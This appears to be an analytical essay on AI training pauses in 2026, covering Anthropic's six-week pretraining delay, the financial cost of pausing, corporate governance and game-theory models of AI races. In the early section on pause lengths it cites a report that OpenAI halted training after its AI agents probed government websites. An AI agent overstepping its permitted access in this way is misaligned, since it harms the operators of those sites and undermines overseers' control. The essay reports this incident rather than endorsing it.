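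Press reports can blur the differences further. Anthropic's announcement in November combined a six-week delay to pretraining, an open-ended pause in general releases and the 14-day wait. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release and to its use by employees. The delay applied to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain, but readers could easily have concluded that the company was withholding a finished one for six weeks.

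The length of a pause can be just as unclear. In September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This ties the halt to the danger, but OpenAI decides when the condition is met. Anthropic gave a date, January, which is easier to check, but said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress.

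The work that continues during a pause matters as much, and a company can slow down without pausing anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. They will stay there indefinitely if the company treats them like the dozens of employees it moved earlier, and losing them might well slow its later models more than six weeks without pretraining would.

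## What would pausing alone cost, and would investors accept it?

A six-week pause would probably cost a leading AI developer a few billion dollars in wasted computing and lost sales. Anthropic, at least, could afford that. A year-long pause would be much harder to afford, because the company has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and is counting on fast growth to pay them.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's was more than three times that, though OpenAI's has presumably also grown a lot since the end of 2025.

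### How much of its lead a developer would lose

Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If "a few months" means three, a six-week pause uses up nearly half of the largest usual lead over an American rival and an eighth to a quarter of the largest usual lead over a Chinese one. Amodei was arguing that his company's delay was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the gaps sound small, but he is also better placed than most people to know how large they are.

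A rival that pulled ahead during a pause would gain revenue only if customers switched to it, and Anthropic's customers could switch quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. (An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public.) Much of the revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their use, or leave, with little or no notice. A business that pays by use can also move part of its work to a rival without ending its contract. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years, which would reduce the revenue it lost in a pause. But by June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less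 than the company's revenue for that quarter alone.

The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of what happens when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models had become less useful in practice than its rivals' and that this slowed its growth. The company's accounts fit this explanation fairly well. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue rose 47 percent, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, after rising 144 percent the quarter before. Some slowdown was due anyway, since a company that size can't keep more than doubling its sales every three months, and Mowshowitz also mentions seasonal effects and customers' unease about how one model retains data. Still, Anthropic took in $5.4 billion more than in the previous quarter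 during what he calls a rough patch, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Slightly weaker models, at least for a few months, seem to have slowed the company's growth without causing its revenue to fall.

Lost growth can be expensive all the same. Suppose, as an illustration, that revenue grows at a steady rate *g* and that a pause of length *d* pushes the whole curve back by *d*. Revenue at any later date is then lower than it would have been by the fraction

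1 − e^(−*gd*).

Growth of 47 percent over a 13-week quarter makes *g* about 0.0295 per week, so a six-week pause lowers revenue by about 16 percent, or $2.75 billion on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company would lose a similar share every quarter until its revenue caught up with where it would have been without the pause.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a delay to a single training run, because part of the growth comes from customers finding new uses for models they already have. If new models account for half of the growth, the loss falls to about $1.4 billion a quarter. Anthropic also expects its growth to slow, which would shrink the loss further. But the calculation doesn't count customers who leave for good, and a pause long enough to put a company well behind its rivals could drive some away.

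### What idle machines cost

Computing is the other obvious expense. Take a firm that must pay $20 billion a year for it, again as an illustration. If every machine stands idle for six weeks, the firm wastes 20 × 6/52, or about $2.3 billion. A real pause stops only some of the machines, and the firm can find other work for many of those. The waste is then

*A* × *w*/52 × *s* × (1 − *r*),

where *A* is the yearly bill, *w* the length of the pause in weeks, *s* the share of the computing that the pause stops, and *r* the share of its value that the firm recovers by using it for something else. The shares in the table are invented.

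| Computing that stops | Value recovered through other work | Waste in six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | None | $2.3 billion |
| 30 percent | None | $690 million |
| 30 percent | 80 percent | $140 million |

The yearly bill in the example is close to Anthropic's. Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or $19.4 billion a year at that rate.

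Anthropic could probably have easily found other uses for machines freed by a pause. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. Together with $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. A company this short of machines could move some of its customers' work onto the freed ones and rent fewer at the higher price. In that case a short training pause might waste almost no computing. How far this would work depends on unpublished details, such as how much of the short-term computing served customers. Machines set up for one enormous training run may also be awkward to use for answering millions of small requests.

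Even the full $2.3 billion would not have strained the company. Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion before the share sale, so six weeks of complete idleness would have used less than 2 percent of them. The sale raised another $81 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself.

### The bills that continue

During a longer pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the computing it has agreed to buy. Many of its contracts are roughly what other industries call take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses what it ordered. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in future purchases from cloud computing companies, much of which Anthropic owes regardless of use. Rijo reports that leases and more recent deals bring the total to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years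 of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

"We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company wrote in the S-1, to generate the cash for these commitments. A six-week pause would make little difference to a twenty-year plan, but a year without better models could make a large one, because new bills would arrive for data centres that the company had ordered expecting its sales to keep multiplying.

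A missed payment could also lead to other defaults. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's warning that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. Lenders might then demand their money early, and Anthropic might lose access to the machines it needs to earn revenue. The cost of a pause could therefore stay modest for months and then jump.

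Anthropic could pause without having to find the cash straight away for the AI chips it rents from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom leases the chips to an Anthropic subsidiary for a quarterly fee. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the fees in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $10 billion of notes would grow by about $930 million in a year, whether or not the chips were doing useful work. Notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent interest.

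Other partners have attached conditions to money they haven't yet paid. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's funding depends on milestones for computing capacity. A pause that hurt sales could cost the company funding as well as income. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't work out how long a pause could last before the company missed one. The revenue condition would probably matter more for a company that withheld a finished model than for one that delayed pretraining.

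Some of these partners also compete with Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI supply it with computing and train their own models. If Anthropic paused, it would keep paying them for computing while they could continue training.

A pause that damaged the company would also cost employees money by lowering the value of their shares. Anthropic has created a class of employee stock that holders lose if they join a rival. That stock carries some votes but no claim on profits, so it does not make a pause more expensive for employees.

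Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards find out what a pause would cost before their companies approve a launch. The finance chief would work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, obligations to customers, cash, forecasts and pay. This is a good idea and would cost little to do. In the example above, leaving every machine idle for 90 days would waste $4.9 billion, but a list of the payments and targets the company would miss, and when, would be more useful than that total. A company's promise to pause is more believable if it has already set aside the money to do so.

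### What Anthropic told investors about delay

According to Sharma, Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that it decides on development and release case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A shareholder who lost money because of such a delay would find it hard to claim to have been misled.

Other parts of the S-1 give investors reason to expect few long delays. Mills notes that Anthropic says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Anthropic also admits that the models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and apply safety measures. A conditional pause commitment would require a halt in that situation, which the S-1 presents as a business risk.

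Mowshowitz read the document closely and was unimpressed. He thinks Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to its work, but would slow down in other ways only if the whole industry did. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He describes its central plan as having AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. About a month after he wrote, Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its own. That counts against the strongest version of his reading, though a company unwilling to sacrifice much for safety could still have accepted a delay of that length.

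Investors may also have a selfish reason to want a pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic accident could do more damage than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. Such an accident could leave the shares worthless. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a pause costs it $5 billion, roughly the cost of the idle machines and one quarter's lost growth in the illustrations above. The pause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an accident by at least half a percentage point.

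Nobody knows whether six weeks of extra security work would achieve that. Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, but much of that danger comes from other companies' models, which a pause by Anthropic would not make safer. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, while the victims of a catastrophe would bear the rest of the damage. So investors who considered only their finances would want less caution than the public should, even if they fully understood the danger.

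### Who can order a pause, and who can overrule one

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has directors who must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term good of humanity.

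The directors may therefore lawfully choose a pause that costs shareholders money. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, a court will generally leave their decision alone if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it and acted within the bounds of sound judgement. Directors of an ordinary company also have a good deal of freedom, and could defend a short pause as protecting the company's long-term value. The special status matters most when a pause would leave shareholders worse off even in the long run.

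Being a public benefit corporation doesn't oblige a company to pause. The company's stated benefit includes developing AI, so directors who decided to carry on could claim to be serving it, and the law would give them the same latitude as if they had paused. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for striking the wrong balance. Members of the public can't, and shareholders are unlikely to object to a decision that makes the company more money.

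Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the status could lead some investors to value the shares less. That would be a rational response to a real chance of costly pauses. Investors would then have allowed for part of the cost when they bought, and would have less reason to sell if a pause came.

Control of the board matters more in practice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its power over a pause is mostly indirect, because it could replace directors who refused to stop a dangerous project. The founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore have no realistic way to vote down a pause, but they can sell their shares or refuse to provide more money later.

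Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He thinks it is sound for corporate governance but has little role in AI safety. If he is right, a pause at Anthropic depends for now mainly on whether its founders want one.

The Trust does have one power that bears directly on competition. Sharma explains that under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether a plan to develop or release a model is safe enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Trust must both approve the report containing that claim. Requiring their approval is sensible here because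 pointing at careless rivals is the easiest excuse for not pausing.

Investors would find it hard to enforce the Trust's agreement with the company. Sharma reports that a shareholder or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a full year before suing, and keep that stake until the lawsuit ends. Nobody who first bought shares at the November listing could meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders can enforce the agreement separately, but if they all agreed to ignore it, few others could object.

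OpenAI's arrangements give more explicit power to halt a release. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has also been a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require the company to hold back a model. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. On paper, that is stricter than the balancing Anthropic's directors do. But the two OpenAI boards began with almost the same members, which weakens the check because a director who had approved the company's plans in one role might have to stop them in the other. Neither company's structure has yet been tested by an open fight over a pause that cost a great deal of money.

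### What the share price showed in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. On 30 November the company announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run, and its shares rose $14.57, or 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45. If the company sold the 825 million shares it had planned to offer, those shares alone gained about $12 billion that day, several times what the delay would cost on any of the estimates above. Investors plainly did not punish the announcement, though it is much less certain that they rewarded it.

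The timing is one reason for doubt. Nolan reports that the shares were up roughly 7 percent when the market opened, after Amodei had published his essay. More than half of the day's gain came later. Investors may have needed time to read the essay, which is more than 4,000 words long, but something else could also have moved the price.

Over the preceding weekend, rumours had also spread among AI insiders that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown. A buyer who believed them might have concluded that Anthropic was further ahead than its rivals knew. Nolan does not connect the rumours to the share price, but they are at least as plausible a reason to buy the shares as a training delay.

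Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors, and investors may have liked the idea of a slower race in which everyone spent less. They may have seen the delay as evidence that the company was confident of its lead. Or they may have feared something worse after an alarming weekend, such as an accident or a much longer halt, and felt relieved. A share price can rise on bad news if investors expected worse.

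The delay may also have looked cheap because it did not interrupt sales of existing products. This explanation is weaker for the open-ended pause in general releases that Anthropic announced at the same time.

Economists who study such events compare a share's movement with that of the market and similar companies on the same day, and then with the share's own usual swings. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish their usual swings. Two days before the listing, the company expected to sell them for between $70 and $78, and they had already reached $91.88 by the last close before the announcement. A large one-day rise in a stock this new is weak evidence about any single cause.

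The price is evidence against the claim that investors will always punish a pause. But it tells us little about how they would react to a six-month halt, or to a delay that made the company miss its forecasts. The third-quarter results may be a better guide to that. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 percent on news of slower growth. He thinks it fell so little only because investors already knew that its models had been struggling.

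Amodei had expected much more resistance. In 2025 he said that trillions of dollars of capital stood opposed to slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks worse. The rise in his company's shares does not prove him wrong, because much of that capital belongs to people who had nothing to lose from the delay. Broadcom, Google and Amazon make money when Anthropic orders chips and data centres, and Anthropic did not announce cancelling any orders. They would have far more reason to object if a pause lasted long enough for Anthropic to order less, or if it spread to all their other customers. Their contracts would also entitle them to much of their money even if every shareholder supported the pause.

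## What does game theory say about promises to pause?

A developer that pauses alone loses something whatever its rivals do, but what the pause achieves depends on how they respond. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions like this, where each side's result depends on what the others do. One of its best-known examples, the prisoner's dilemma, has become the standard description of the AI race. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone may be safer if all of them slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. If that is right, a promise to pause is worth little unless something enforces it. But a few changes in the assumed gains and losses turn the race into a different game, in which developers would keep such promises willingly.

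### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. If they make the same choice, each earns 5. If only one continues, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. Continuing also risks a catastrophe, in which each developer would lose H, measured in the same units as the earnings. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both pause, 0.15 if one continues and 0.20 if both do. These numbers are invented, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a 15 percent risk when a country races to build superintelligence.

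A developer's payoff is its earnings minus the expected cost of a catastrophe. For three values of H, the payoffs are:

| What they do | H = 20 | H = 40 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One continues alone | Continuer 6, pauser −2 | Continuer 3, pauser −5 | Continuer −6, pauser −14 |
| Both continue | 1 each | −3 each | −15 each |

At H = 20, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Continuing gives it 6 instead of 5 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of −2 if the other continues. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both paused. A would break a promise to pause even if it were certain that B would keep one.

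At H = 40, each developer does best by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 5 and continuing yields 3. If the rival continues, pausing yields −5 and continuing yields −3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both developers pause and one in which both continue. In each, neither developer gains by changing only its own choice. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, A expects 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) from pausing and 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) from continuing. Pausing is at least as good as continuing when *q* is 0.5 or more.

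At H = 100, a developer does best to pause whether its rival pauses or continues, because its loss from the added danger would exceed what it could earn by continuing.

A developer does better by pausing than by continuing against a rival that pauses if 5 > 9 − 0.15H, which means H above about 27. Against a rival that continues, pausing is better if 1 − 0.15H > 5 − 0.20H, which means H above 80. Between those values, a developer should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is at least 40/H − 0.5. That threshold is 83 percent at H = 30 and 17 percent at H = 60.

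### Beliefs about danger decide which game it is

Developers act on their estimate of the danger, which may be far from the actual danger. If both probabilities of catastrophe were half as large, the payoffs for H = 40 would be the same as those now listed for H = 20. Two companies could therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but be playing different games, only because one puts a lone developer's risk at 15 percent and the other at 7.5 percent.

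This kind of disagreement is a serious problem for a joint pause. Suppose A's beliefs correspond to H = 40 and B's to H = 20. B will continue whatever A does, and if A knows this, it will continue too. If A is more worried, at H = 100, it pauses anyway, and B, the less worried developer, takes the lead.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates how likely catastrophe must be for a race to superintelligence to become an assurance game. In its model, the winner either controls its AI and collects a prize, or fails and dooms everyone. The chance of doom must exceed 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post adds that several heads of AI companies have publicly put the risk at around those levels or called it real, so by their own assessments they should be able to cooperate.

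A commenter objected that these ratios may not fit the people in charge. A leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death might value winning about as much as he fears doom, in which case the risk would have to reach about 50 percent. This is a good objection, since outsiders don't know what the leaders want from winning.

The post also corrects a common argument for racing, that losing would be terrible. How bad losing is doesn't affect when the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-developer example, the threshold of 27 depends on the lone continuer's 9 and the 5 from pausing together, not on the lone pauser's 1. The lone pauser's payoff does affect how much trust a pause requires. If it were −3, a developer at H = 40 would have to be 75 percent confident that its rival would pause, instead of 50 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs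 themselves, arguing that racing adds to several kinds of risk and makes opponents more likely to race.

The game also depends on how the risks from different developers combine. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares two extremes for companies deciding whether to let AI systems build their own successors. If the risks add up, then as the danger grows the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which nobody should go ahead, without becoming an assurance game in between. If the second developer adds no risk, the assurance game lasts however great the danger becomes. The example above lies between these extremes, because the second developer adds 5 points to the first one's 15. If it added nothing, no value of H would make a developer pause while its rival continued. Whether a careful developer's pause lowers the total risk is therefore a central question,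 but the answer is built into the model as an assumption.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game, since doing nothing dangerous ought to be the default. He explains it by habit, imagining neighbours in a possibly very flammable house who have always burned small candles and keep lighting candles when the shops have only huge ones left. AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead, so each may expect the others to continue even after the danger has changed. If he is right, a public promise could help simply by breaking that expectation.

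It is hard to tell from company leaders' statements which game they think they are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin* that Hassabis voiced a preference for a joint pause at Davos, and that Amodei shared it but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say the same, because it also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. At H = 40, a developer would stop once its rivals had stopped, so it would need only good evidence about them. At H = 20, it would carry on even then, so it would need enforcement.

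Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived danger is rising and that this makes a moratorium on superintelligence more plausible, citing open letters and opinion polls. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, and polls of the public are weak evidence of what the decision-makers believe. They are still right about the more general point that pausing can become the selfish choice for a country or company that changes its mind about the danger.

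Danger is only one of the numbers that someone could try to change. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that help companies cooperate on safety, and each has a counterpart in the example:

- high trust, which is the probability *q*
- a large shared gain from cooperating, which is the 5 for pausing together
- limited losses for a company that cooperates alone, which is the lone pauser's 1
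- a small advantage from exploiting others' restraint, which is the lone continuer's 9
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates, which is the cost of continuing together

Even a modest cut in the lone continuer's earnings, from 9 to 7, through a law or an agreement among customers, would turn the prisoner's dilemma at H = 20 into an assurance game, though each developer would need to be 75 percent confident that the other would pause. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage from being first, and they acknowledge that AI developers may not have one. Without that advantage, developers would have much less reason to race.

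### What repetition adds

Rivals that meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose that A and B play the H = 20 game in every period, and each pauses as long as the other does but continues forever once it catches the other cheating. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a catastrophe causes a loss of H but does not end the game. The discount factor δ is what a payoff in the next period is worth today, as a fraction of its full value. It is low if a company is impatient or the rivalry may end soon.

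Pausing forever is worth 5/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 6 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good as cheating if δ is 0.2 or more, so even a very impatient company would cooperate.

If cheating takes six periods to detect, the cheater collects 6 in each of those periods before retaliation begins. The condition tightens to δ⁶ ≥ 0.2, or δ of at least about 0.765. With monthly periods, a company that discounts money at 10 percent a year has a discount factor of about 0.99, so ordinary commercial impatience would not break this promise. The promise is more likely to fail because nobody detects the cheating at all, or because the rivalry ends before retaliation can hurt the cheater.

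Permanent retaliation would also be reckless. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe per period, the chance of at least one within ten periods is 89 percent, and the punisher would suffer along with the cheater. Threatening just two periods of joint racing would be enough to deter patient developers, because those periods would cost a cheater 8, more than the 6 it would gain in total by cheating for six periods. Both developers could then go back to pausing. Each could also more easily believe that its rival would carry out this shorter threat.

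Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version. Two companies can each change their speed of development at any time, from a full stop to flat out. The level of ability that is safe rises steadily as safety research progresses. Whenever the leading company is above that level, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the simplest case, the risk is a constant rate λ. Three other numbers matter: α, the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development. Racing and pacing then depend on two thresholds:

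- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race and cannot sustain a safe pace
- between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium
- above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but a safe pace is

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The pattern is close to that of the simple example, but here both thresholds also fall as safety research speeds up. Investing in that research therefore makes the models safer and restraint easier to sustain.

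They also examine secrecy, supposing that a company's progress becomes visible to its rival only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. In the middle range, with a limit on how high the risk can climb, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. A cheater uses the delay to build a lead, which it keeps even when its rival later decides to race. Pacing fails at low risk and survives above the upper threshold, whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay.

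### When one developer can win for good

All these threats work only if the cheater can still be punished when its rival finds out. Suppose instead that six periods of racing alone are enough to win permanently, perhaps because the winner's AI then improves itself faster than anyone else can match. The cheater then never faces retaliation. At H = 20, it gets at least 6 in every period instead of 5, so it will break its promise however patient it is.

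A chance of winning can be enough to make a developer break its promise to pause. Suppose a developer that cheats has probability *x* of gaining a permanent lead before its rival notices, and that the lead is worth 20 per period. If it fails to gain the lead, both developers race and the cheater gets 1 per period. Even a developer that values the distant future as much as the present will cheat if *x* is above 21 percent.

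A decisive prize also makes an assurance game harder to maintain. At H = 40, the developers can pause together without any threat of punishment. But if winning raises the lone continuer's earnings from 9 to 12, the threshold for an assurance game rises from 27 to 47, and the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly finds that when states compete over a dangerous military technology, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

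It is far from certain that the AI race has a finish line. In 2019, Askell and colleagues called the case for one speculative and thought that companies might be competing indefinitely to stay ahead. That would give companies more reason to keep their promises, since a company that expects to face the same rivals in ten years has more to lose from cheating. But a developer that believes, even wrongly, that the next year will decide the race has little reason to care about retaliation afterwards.

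### Three ways to word the promise

A developer can promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do, to pause if they pause, or to pause only while it is ahead. These promises work quite differently, even if the developer is certain to keep them.

An unconditional promise is most useful in the assurance game. At H = 40, if A binds itself to pause, B does best to pause too, and both get 5 instead of the −3 from racing. At H = 20, B takes advantage and continues, which leaves A with −2. At H = 100, B would have paused without any promise. So A should make an unconditional promise if it is confident that B sees a similar danger. If B is less worried, A ends up with −5 and would have lost less by racing.

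A promise to match the rival works in the prisoner's dilemma as well. B can then choose only between both pausing, which gives it 5, and both racing, which gives it 1, so it prefers to pause. But at H = 20, A's promise has to be binding, because once B has paused, A would get 6 by racing and only 5 by pausing. A must also be able to see what B is doing. If both developers promise only to match, both can keep their promises without ever pausing, as could the company leaders who say they would pause if everyone else did.

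*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests a promise of this kind in a simulated population of developers that copy whichever strategies do well. Each developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, but a winner that worked unsafely may lose everything it gained. If the chance of that loss is below 33 percent, the group does best when developers work unsafely. Above 78 percent, individual developers choose safety without any pressure. In between, the group would do better with safe work, but unsafe work tends to spread.

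Two developers can promise each other to work safely, and the promise counts only if both make it. A developer that keeps its promise can then punish a cheating partner by slowing it down, but this also slows the punisher. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise, punish cheats, and work unsafely alongside anyone who refuses to promise. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

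The result supports matching promises backed by a penalty, but it applies only loosely to a pause. In this model, a disaster takes away the reckless developer's winnings and leaves its careful rival unharmed. It is also not obvious how one AI company could slow down another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation, which is the sanction developers already face.

A promise to pause only while ahead, like the one Anthropic's old escape clause allowed, amounts to a matching promise with a delay, because the leader responds only once its rival has caught up. If the lead is six periods long, a rival at H = 20 can race for six periods before the leader responds, as if the leader had taken that long to detect the cheating.

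The rival also has more reason to race than in the basic example, since a pause keeps it in second place. Suppose that pausing together gives the leader 7 and the follower 3, and that the follower could still earn 9 by continuing alone and overtaking. The follower will then join the pause only if H is above 40, instead of 27. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern between countries. When the gap in ability is large enough and the danger lies in a certain range, the leading country prefers to pause, while the trailing country prefers to race because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

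Whether a pause is worthwhile for the leader depends on what happens after the follower catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader can sensibly wait for its rival if both will then keep to a safe pace. If the rival will keep racing, the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. In one numerical example, the leader gets 0.3396 by waiting first and 0.3448 by racing from the start, measured against its initial profits. The difference is small, but it is enough to make a purely selfish leader race. A developer that promises to pause while ahead should therefore also say what it will do once its lead is gone.

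*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives some reason for hope about followers. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This result does not extend to highly adversarial competitors.

### What rivals do not know about each other

The example so far assumes that A knows how worried B is. Suppose instead that H = 40 and A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B privately sees little danger and will continue regardless. A will pause only if the overall chance that B pauses is at least 50 percent, so a worried B must pause with a probability of at least 83 percent. But a worried B has the same doubts about A. Two developers that are both willing to pause may therefore race because each suspects that the other is not.

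Even in an assurance game, a promise to pause needs backing, such as a visible first step that would leave a developer that planned to cheat worse off. At H = 40, a developer that intends to continue gets 3 if its rival pauses and −3 if the rival continues, so it gains if its promise persuades the rival to pause. Honest and dishonest developers therefore both have a reason to make the promise.

Conditional promises to pause are also hard to verify, because each developer knows much more about its own safeguards than its rivals do. A developer with poor safeguards has good reason to claim they are excellent, because excellent safeguards would justify continuing. When a developer continues, its rivals can't easily tell whether it has broken its promise or the condition for pausing was never met.

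*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models of the AI race, found that giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team dislikes another team's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (another team's win is as bad as a disaster).

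If nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own, *n* teams choose safety µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With half the enmity, it falls to zero. At full enmity, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions if its lead is large and cuts them if a rival is close. It would do so without any promise, which suggests that a promise to be careful only while well ahead may add little to self-interest.

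*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities may lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, or harder if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on the race. Amodei thinks the American developers are close to one another, so publishing exact comparisons of their unreleased models could plausibly make them less careful.

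This need not conflict with the case for embedded evaluators, because news about who is ahead can intensify a race, while news about who has kept a promise can make the promise safer to keep. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is strong, then choose their level of safety once and never respond to each other, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching their rivals and can react. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company had paused without revealing how good its best model was, though a rival trying to judge how much danger it was in would want to know both.

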